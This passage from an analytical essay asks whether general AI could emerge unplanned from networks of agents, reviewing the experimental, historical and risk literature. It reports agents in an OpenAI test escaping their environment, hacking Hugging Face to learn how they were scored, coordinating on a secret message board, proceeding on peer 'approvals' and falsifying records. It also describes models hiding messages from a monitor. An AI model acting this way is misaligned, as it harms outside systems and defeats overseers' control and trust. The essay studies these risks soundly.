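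Almost all the agents in these experiments were general-purpose models with different instructions, though Kim and colleagues mixed different models in 13 trials. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored 2 points above, mostly because of their stronger members. Even these trials reveal little about narrow systems. A fraud detector and a program that estimates repair costs have almost no skills in common, so each contributes something the other lacks. But neither can seek clarification of an odd request or detect that an instruction makes no sense. A network of such systems might therefore cover more ground than a team of copies but also break down more easily.

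The researchers chose every team's members and decided who could talk to whom. On an open network, agents would have different owners, and some would exaggerate their skills. In Minecraft, organising the agents badly reduced a modest success rate to a very low one, and a network that nobody designed would presumably contain many bad arrangements. Competition might weed them out, as it does among human suppliers, but none of these experiments included competition or ran long enough for it to have an effect. A better test of the premise would link specialised systems from different makers, each useless outside its own job, and give the network tasks that none of the makers had in mind.

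## How general ability has arisen so far

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence is historical. Ten years ago, no AI system could draft a contract, repair a program and explain a tax rule, and now many can. Most of that breadth came from single models rather than from linking specialised products, so it offers little precedent for the argument that general AI could arise unintentionally. The companies that trained the best-known models had often announced that they wanted general AI.

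### AGI as a declared aim

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", although the company would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. Google DeepMind says its research is ultimately leading to AGI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper about regulating the most advanced models, lists similar statements from Anthropic and from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), AGI was once a fringe idea but is now a rallying cry for the leading laboratories and guides their research roadmaps and marketing.

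The marketing is a reason for caution, because a company can easily declare an aim and may do so to impress investors. It can also stop mentioning the aim without changing its work. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 gave AGI much less emphasis than the charter had, and treated it as one part of a wider rollout of AI. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Five months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

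Google DeepMind has been more consistent. In September 2026 it opened the DeepMind Institute, whose three directors wrote of the need "to ensure we build AGI safely". Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that they define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and expect the remaining gaps to close soon. One of the directors, Shane Legg, added that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

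Observers disagree about how common the goal of AGI is among Chinese developers. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers mostly talk less about AGI and compete on other things, with Wu and the founder of DeepSeek as exceptions. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that the startup Zhipu also has an AGI goal. So at least some large Chinese developers are aiming at general AI, but they may not be typical of the industry.

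### Counting the projects

Two surveys have tried to list every project in the world working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, mostly in universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. The 2020 survey appears to be the latest count of this kind.

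Nearly all of the rise from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from better searching. Of the 45 projects on the first list, 33 were still active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 new ones, but they found 26 of these only because they now also searched a startup database and a code-sharing site and took suggestions from readers. With the old methods, they would have counted 46 projects, made up of the 33 still active and the other 13 additions. When they recounted 2017 using everything they now knew, they got 70.

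Most of the projects were small. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the threshold for a "large" project at about 50 full-time staff, and the largest project had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two tried to simulate brains and have had little visible part in the general-purpose models that followed.

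The groups that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out are the most interesting ones for the question of intention. Groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) were excluded unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually and they would have dominated the results. Google Brain therefore appears in an appendix as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". Yet its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and Google later merged the group with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The appendix also records no sign of an AGI project at Alibaba.

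The exclusion was sensible for a survey of declared aims, but it shows that such aims are a poor guide to where a breakthrough will come from. Many of the 72 projects aimed at AGI and had almost no influence on how AI became broad, while a group that didn't count as aiming at it supplied an essential part, the transformer. Supporters of unintended emergence can fairly cite this example, because the transformer's inventors introduced it as a better way to translate between languages. But turning that design into a broad model took further work, much of it done by OpenAI, which was one of the 72 projects.

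### One objective, many abilities

At each point in its training text, a language model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every token) that could come next, and training adjusts it so that the words that really came next become more probable. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave each word wᵢ after seeing the words before it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a word is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the model gave it 1/8.

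Knowing many subjects and having many skills helps a model predict varied text, even though the formula specifies none of them. A model that can add will better predict what follows "17 + 25 =". One that knows some French will do better on a page from a phrasebook, and one that can follow an argument will do better on the last paragraph of a legal judgment. Nobody has to list these abilities, because the people who wrote the text already used them.

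OpenAI's GPT series turned this into a working method. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the first GPT model learned from a large body of text, and researchers then adapted it to each task with a modest number of labelled examples. GPT-3, released in 2020, often needed no further training. In few-shot prompting, a user types a few examples of a task, such as three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

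### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noticed that some abilities seemed to be missing from small models and present in large ones, and they called these abilities emergent. This differs from the weak emergence of ant colonies and markets. A model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) falls smoothly as models grow, a trend researchers have tracked across more than seven orders of magnitude, but performance on particular tasks did not always improve as smoothly. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition and similar sums stayed near zero in the smaller versions, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In LaMDA, another family of models, the same rise came only at 68 billion.

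Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how badly experts could misjudge what was coming. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and recommended building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, then succeeded.

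Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng explains this with a combination lock in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The expected score is then p¹⁰.

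| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same model. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-step chain of agents, with digits in place of steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems to give partly correct answers some credit, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

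Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise steady progress, and they found that on six of their tasks the loss improved even among models that scored no better than chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right. Smoother scoring can reveal progress there too. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% while a wrong option stands at 35%, it still chooses the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change even though it is much closer to being right.

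Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two kinds of reply since then. Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size and found that some abilities appear once the loss falls below a certain point, even with continuous scoring. Lu and colleagues argued that most of the supposedly emergent abilities are one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the examples in the prompt. They attributed the rest to in-context learning combined with memory and a knowledge of language.

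*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes whether abilities emerge suddenly as still contested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that overall performance improves steadily but particular abilities can arrive unpredictably, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. Its example is adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted the models to work step by step.

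The choice between Du and Lu matters more here than the choice of scoring. If Lu and colleagues are right, a model's breadth comes largely from one flexible capacity that applies to many tasks, unlike in Kilov's archipelago of experts. Breadth would then be harder to assemble from parts that lack this capacity. Linking a fraud detector to a heating controller doesn't enable either to learn a new task from three examples.

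### From text to many tasks

Training on text gives a model breadth, but it doesn't make the model do what a user asks. Given a question, a raw language model may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore trained models further, and the first method relevant to breadth was instruction tuning. They collected many existing tasks, rewrote each as an instruction, and trained the model on the mixture. They then tested it on tasks outside the mixture to see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general.

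In the experiments that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how models are designed and trained, and later methods may bring the ability to models that seemed too small for it.

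More recently, developers have relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. At first the tasks were mainly mathematics problems and programming exercises, because a computer can check the answers. Developers now also use simulated websites and office software, where the model must take many steps before it gets a score. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that nobody asked for, such as the internal debates that Evans and colleagues reported.

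Training one model on many separate, narrow exercises produced a broad system, which resembles the argument for unintended general AI more closely than anything else in the history of language models. But because the exercises all trained the same model, training could adjust the whole model to serve all of them at once. A patchwork of narrow products would be connected only by messages, and no shared process would tune the products to each other. Generality is also less likely to be an accident here than in training on text, because someone at the laboratory has to choose and pay for each exercise, and a company that buys ten thousand different exercises evidently wants a model that can do many things.

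### In what sense it was unintended

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), point out that writers on language models use "emergence" to mean two things: a sudden jump in performance as models grow, and any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, such as legal reasoning or drawing analogies. The dispute over scoring concerns only the sudden jumps. Even if every ability improved smoothly as models grew, GPT-3 would still have learned to unscramble words without anyone at OpenAI setting out to teach it.

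By the test suggested earlier, a developer did not aim for an ability that played no part in the reasons for training the model. On that test, the developers of the early language models did not aim for most of the models' individual abilities, but they did aim for breadth. OpenAI called its paper on GPT-2 *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and its paper on GPT-3 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and both titles describe models that can take on many tasks. The developers wanted a wide range of abilities and let the training text determine which ones the models learned.

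The record fits the earlier table's row for a model that turns out broader than its makers expected, which is only partly unaimed. "Unnoticed" fits rather better. Wei and colleagues observed that few-shot prompted tasks are not explicitly part of the training, and that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what the models can do. Step-by-step prompting supports this, because it improved arithmetic in models already in use. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the same division between general progress that researchers expect and specific abilities that surprise even the designers. None of these models was unowned, since one company trained each and could withdraw it.

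Ng argues that if abilities grow gradually, as the smooth curves suggest, developers who keep testing their systems will have plenty of time to spot a problem. That is reasonable when one company trains models in a series of sizes, because it can test the small ones, plot the trend and look for trouble before it trains the next. A network of products from different suppliers has no smaller versions that anyone has tested on the same tasks. Its abilities might also grow smoothly, but to see this, somebody would have to choose a measure and apply it to the network, and no supplier has an obvious reason to do so.

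### Specialists and general-purpose models

The first GPT model is a clear case of a general model outperforming specialized ones. In 2018, most language software still consisted of separate systems, each designed and trained for one task, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model on thousands of books, then adapted it to twelve such tasks with only small changes. It set new records on nine of them, outperforming systems built specifically for each task. The advantage came from the training on books, because a model without it has to learn both the language and the task from a limited set of labelled examples.

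Specialisation continued after this result, but the cheapest way to make a specialist was now to adapt a general model. This is why many of the specialists in the patchwork hypothesis are general-purpose models in scaffolding.

Specialized systems have lasted longer where the data isn't text. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It had learned from known protein sequences and structures, and it can't draft a letter or plan an experiment. DeepMind was on the list of AGI projects, so even a company that aims at general AI may find a narrow system worth building.

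A general-purpose agent can run a program like AlphaFold as a tool and use the predicted protein shape to plan the next experiment. This combination fits the patchwork hypothesis better than the history of GPT does, because it pairs a broad model with a narrow one. AlphaFold couldn't plan the project, and the general model might be unable to predict the shape by itself.

Pairing a general-purpose model with a specialised protein model would still be a weak precedent for unintended general AI. Somebody has to connect the two, probably for a purpose chosen in advance, and the pair gains one skill rather than a wide range. The specialised model's advantage may not last either, since general-purpose models may learn to do the same work. A convincing test of the pairing would compare the general model alone, the specialised model with a human biologist, and the two models together, using the same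 proteins and laboratory budget for each.

### Teams that made discoveries

Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, argues that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together, rather than what each can do alone. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a very small colony, but it helps in judging that claim because the division of work is known. An internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it.

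Both models belonged to one company, which wanted a proof. Astra is a general-purpose model, so the pair can't show that narrow systems add up to a general one. The pair is an example of a useful division of labour, in which one system proposes and another checks, much as Drexler recommended. But the internal model might also have been able to formalise its own proof.

The large teams of agents that have solved open problems in mathematics raise the same difficulty. A single agent with the same model and far more time might have found the same proof, or it might have failed without others to check its steps. The controlled experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how well the problem divides into parts, but nobody can repeat the comparison many times for a single proof.

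### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenAI owned both of its models and wanted a particular result from them. OpenClaw and Moltbook are closer to the market of agents, in which nobody directs the whole. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building multi-purpose agents that run continuously on a computer. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Evans and colleagues regard the two as "embryonic glimpses" of a society with billions of interacting minds.

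OpenClaw agents fit the argument well in that nobody planned their population as a whole. Each owner sets up an agent for private reasons, although the people who run the network decide what an agent can post and see. The agents don't fit the argument's starting point, because each one is multi-purpose from the start. It gets that breadth from the general-purpose model that runs it rather than from interacting with other agents.

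It is least certain what the agents have achieved together. Evans and colleagues offer the platforms as illustrations and give no measurements. A large volume of messages wouldn't settle the question, because agents can exchange many messages without finishing a task that was beyond them individually, as the groups of copies did when they filled a transcript with apologies. The human owners also make it harder to judge. An ingenious plan posted on Moltbook may have come from the agent that posted it, from another agent's post, or from an owner who told the agent what to write.

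A useful test would give the network a task that its best single agent fails at, even with a large budget. Researchers would record whether agents with different owners found one another, divided the work and delivered a result without human intervention, and what each agent contributed. Until someone does this on a large scale, open networks support the second premise but not yet the third. They are evidence that people will readily connect their agents with little thought about the system they form.

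### What remains of the argument

General ability has so far arisen inside single models, whose developers wanted breadth even where they couldn't have listed the abilities they would get. This counts against the argument in its original form, in which a great many narrow systems join up and become general. The Navier–Stokes proof involved two models, but it came from one laboratory that deliberately put them to work.

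But this history covers only a few years, and for most of that time the conditions the argument requires didn't exist. The protocols that make it easy to link systems date only from late 2024 and 2025. A dense network has had little time to form, so its absence is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The success of single models is stronger evidence, because it removes much of the reason to wait for a network. If one model can already do most of what an office needs, the office's owner has less to gain from assembling forty narrow systems.

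A more modest version of the idea remains plausible. The systems in a future network would already be broad but uneven, as today's models are, and connecting them would unintentionally fill their remaining gaps. A firm might connect a general-purpose agent to a protein model, a legal database and another company's agent, each for an ordinary reason, and end up with a system that had no important weakness left. AlphaFold suggests that a specialist system can still add something to a very capable general model. How much a network could gain depends on how often that happens, and it may happen less often with each new model.

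## Whether an unplanned arrival would be more dangerous than a planned one

Suppose the modest version is right, and a firm or a market ends up with general AI by connecting broad but uneven systems for ordinary reasons. There are four reasons to think this would be worse than a laboratory developing the same ability on purpose. There would be no point at which anyone could test the whole system, nobody would own it, no single switch would stop it, and competition might give it goals that nobody had chosen.

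A patchwork has no release that could be delayed for testing, and Tomašev and colleagues think people might not recognise it immediately. A regulator could only test the network as it was on a given date, and it might have gained or lost a dozen members by the time the tests ended.

Ownership matters most when something goes wrong. An insurer's AI agent might wrongly refuse a storm claim after relying on a weather firm's agent, a garage's agent and an outside fraud checker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, identifies two legal difficulties in such cases. A court may find neither the developer nor the user of an agent liable because neither could reasonably have expected the harm. And even if every agent has a responsible owner, the court still has to divide the blame. The law can already handle shared blame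 by letting the victim recover the full sum from any responsible party, but this works only if there is one.

The insurer can switch off its own orchestrator, but the other agents in a market would keep running and probably find another supplier. A government could order data centres to close, but if hospitals and banks depended on the network by then, the order might do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Switching off a single model that everyone relied on would be just as harmful, though, so this problem isn't specific to networks.

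As for goals, Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks use computing power and slow agents down, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. This can happen without anyone wanting careless agents, as long as customers prefer cheaper and faster service. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each try to increase engagement or remove unpopular posts, and that together shift users' political views. They attribute a goal to a group only where that helps predict its behaviour, so the example doesn't require the bots to want anything.

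### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, which tell them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each model followed its own rules, so testing either one alone would not have revealed a problem. The experiment shows that specialisation,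 which is supposed to make a patchwork of systems capable, can also make those systems incompatible. However, it was small and used weak models, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

Better communication does less to prevent conflict, because the agents' owners want different things. The report describes a set of simulations in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. An agent can obey its owner perfectly and still overfish, so making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't make the group safe.

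The evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting programs widely in 2017. Economists later found that adoption had raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. This strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut one another, which they could have done without being told to. It is perhaps the best example of competition producing a goal that no one chose, and it involved narrow programs with different owners. The owners had little reason to investigate because they profited from it.

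These failures show that linked systems can do harm that tests of single systems miss. None of them requires general AI, and they don't show that a network would become general. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of groups acting as agents in their own right speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no such case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

### The flash crash of 2010

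Sensible rules can combine badly. In a harmless case in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to about $24 million. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27 times. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and ten rounds made the book almost eleven times as expensive.

The same kind of loop did far more damage on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to US regulators' official investigation, a large fund was using an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume without bringing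 in any lasting buyers, so the fund's program sold faster and prices fell further.

Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded the high-speed programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. Nobody intended this result, and testing any one program on its own would probably not have revealed it.

But the crash also shows the value of a system having an owner and a way to stop it. The futures exchange had installed an automatic pause, which stopped trading for five seconds and broke the loop, and prices began to recover. When agents deal directly with one another, there is no exchange to install such a pause. The crash was also obvious because everyone could see prices falling, whereas a slower failure might give no such warning.

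### Losing control slowly

Three well-known scenarios describe slow failures. The first comes from *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes committed, and a company can measure complaints more easily than whether its customers are better off. In the scenario, as AI gets better at improving these measurements, they become a worse guide to what people wanted. People correct the worst cases at first, but eventually the systems become too complicated for them to correct. Institutions then produce good figures while people lose their influence over the future.

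Christiano also described a more abrupt ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence and behave well as long as this gains them influence. If a war or natural disaster then made many of them fail at once, people might be too dependent on them to recover.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is closer to the market of agents. In its best-known story, companies buy software that advises managers, and the software gradually takes over the managers' work. Companies that automate more outcompete the rest. These automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. By then people can't follow or stop what the companies are doing, and production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and oxygen.

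Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that would continue even if different agents carried out its parts. If one company withdrew, a competitor would take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, says the roles in a market explain such outcomes better than particular firms do. On this view, it matters more whether the market has monopolies, unions or effective regulation than whether a given firm behaves well.

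One objection is that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would also be automated and efficient, but its shareholders need oxygen, so it is unclear when the company would start to act against them. The most likely reason it would is that clean air benefits everyone, while the company that pays to protect it bears the whole cost. But this is an ordinary pollution problem, and governments have solved some of those with laws. The story therefore depends on governments being unable or unwilling to act.

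Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain why governments might not act. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to fear a strike, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens. People's losses of influence can also reinforce each other, since wealth influences politics and culture, which influence who gets wealth. They stress that none of this requires AI systems to coordinate to seize power.

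*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from paid jobs, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. A break at any point would prevent the outcome. For example, people who lost their jobs could still live well if they owned shares in the automated companies or received a public income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

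Two of the three scenarios don't depend on an unplanned arrival, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Institutions could lose their need for people just as easily if one laboratory built general AI on purpose and sold it to every employer, and a single model could optimize for bad measurements just as a network could. Only the production web needs many separate systems, and even those could come from developers who were aiming at general AI.

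### Why a network might be safer

A network that grows slowly gives people time to notice small failures before large ones, but they may need years. Economists published the evidence on petrol stations' margins in 2020, about three years after the programs spread, even though the case involved a single product whose price is on public display. The network could also become more capable suddenly, if a better orchestrator can make far more use of the same members.

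A network of bounded services may also contain no system with a long-term goal, as Drexler hoped. That would make a deliberate takeover less likely, but it wouldn't prevent a production web, which causes harm without anyone planning it.

Power might also be more widely spread. If a thousand firms each own part of the network, no single firm can direct it, and if one part fails, others may be able to replace it. Hammond and colleagues list greater decentralisation and robustness among the benefits that their report almost entirely leaves out, so the report is not an overall assessment of networks.

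Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single model. The network they describe is a market that somebody has designed, with registered agents and controlled access to the outside world. This is a good argument for deliberately building general AI as a network, but a network that formed by accident would have none of these features unless someone added them later.

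Even messages that an overseer can read may contain hidden information. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers told language models to conceal messages in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. Without special training for the task, GPT-4 got its messages past the monitor 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time.

Many of the parts may also be copies of the same model, which would make them less able to make up for each other's failures. If three AI reviewers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of them (0.1³). If half of each reviewer's misses instead come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about 5%, fifty times as many.

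A weakness that many agents share can also let an attack spread among them. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which one doctored image, passed along in routine exchanges, could corrupt a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of rounds this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If every corrupted agent corrupts one more in each round, the total doubles each time and passes a million after 20 rounds (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000). A network built on several unrelated models would probably resist this better, but there are few leading models because they are expensive to train.

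### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately formed a group, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

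OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Greenblatt's summary, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

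Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the test was scored. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but their reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. The scorer did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

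OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which erases the board, and agents create a new one |
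| 10–13 July | Agents find a way into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the break-in |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting by OpenAI staff and the company's discovery of what its agents had done. The people who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its importance. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

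This is evidence against the idea that people would notice an unplanned network in time, since OpenAI owned every agent and had records of their reasoning. But once OpenAI understood the problem, it could stop the evaluations and isolate the model within days. In an open market, no one would have had the authority to do either.

The most relevant part of the incident is how the agents behaved as a group. They divided the work without people telling them to. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which would have been no use to a lone agent. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. That makes the incident stronger evidence for collective capability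 in an undesigned group than anything from Moltbook. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents sometimes obstructed each other, and in the period under investigation they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

The agents also picked up goals from one another. One agent noted that an action would be unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. When the attack began, 533 agents had spent at least four hours on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. But some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of one model evidently share tendencies but don't always make the same choice.

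The evidence on whether people can inspect a network's exchanges is mixed. Outside investigators could reconstruct most of what happened because the agents had left so many readable messages. However, the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the agent records examined. The falsifications found were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material, and OpenAI had excluded the earlier training, its own safeguards and its response from the investigation.

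The incident was not a case of unintended general AI, because the agents were already broad and came from a project that OpenAI had planned. OpenAI believes their habit of communicating came from training that deliberately taught agents to work together. In the earlier terms, the group was unaimed and for a long time unnoticed, but OpenAI owned it throughout.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, warns that it might be the last one. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent further incidents.

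### The dangers of a planned project

The incident is at least as much a warning about planned projects as about an unplanned arrival, because one faulty training process affected a very large number of agents. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Every copy of the resulting model could inherit this behavior, whereas in a network of unrelated models, one supplier's mistake would affect only that supplier's agents.

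A developer that can spread a fault to every copy of its system can also repair every copy. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. In a market of a thousand suppliers, someone would have to persuade each supplier to make such a change.

Racing is another danger of planned projects. Suppose that three more months of testing would reveal a serious fault, but a rival will release a similar model in two months. The developer that waits may lose its customers, and the world may get the same fault from the rival anyway. If nobody were aiming at general AI, there would be no race to build it, although suppliers in a network would still race for customers. But a developer can decide to slow down. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, put its largest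 planned run on hold and briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

Planned general AI could also concentrate power. Today, a government or company that wants to do something outrageous needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. The owner of a general AI that obeyed every order would need far fewer people. Making AI perfectly obedient would worsen this danger, because its safety would then depend on the person who controls it.

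A patchwork would reduce this danger only if its members ran on models from many developers. If a thousand firms all rented their agents from the same three laboratories, those laboratories could change or withdraw most of the network, and a fault in one model could affect hundreds of firms at once. Such a network would have shared faults, like a planned project, but no owner. It would probably be more dangerous than a well-run laboratory project. This kind of network also seems the most likely to form, because leading models are expensive to train and agents built on them are cheap to connect.

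## What planning for safety would involve

A firm that rents agents built on a few leading models cannot control how laboratories trained those models, but it can still make many decisions before it connects the agents. Planning for safety here means making those decisions before general ability emerges, while nobody yet depends on the network and changes are easy to make.

Suppose a hospital group wants to link 200 specialised agents through an orchestrator. Some read scans, others book operating theatres, order drugs or write to patients, and a few deal with suppliers' agents outside the group. The managers want shorter waiting lists and have no interest in general AI. To plan for safety, they would still have to decide how general the network should be, which abilities need which safeguards, and how to notice an ability that no single agent has. They would then have to design the connections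 and give someone the power to stop the whole network.

### Whether to seek generality at all

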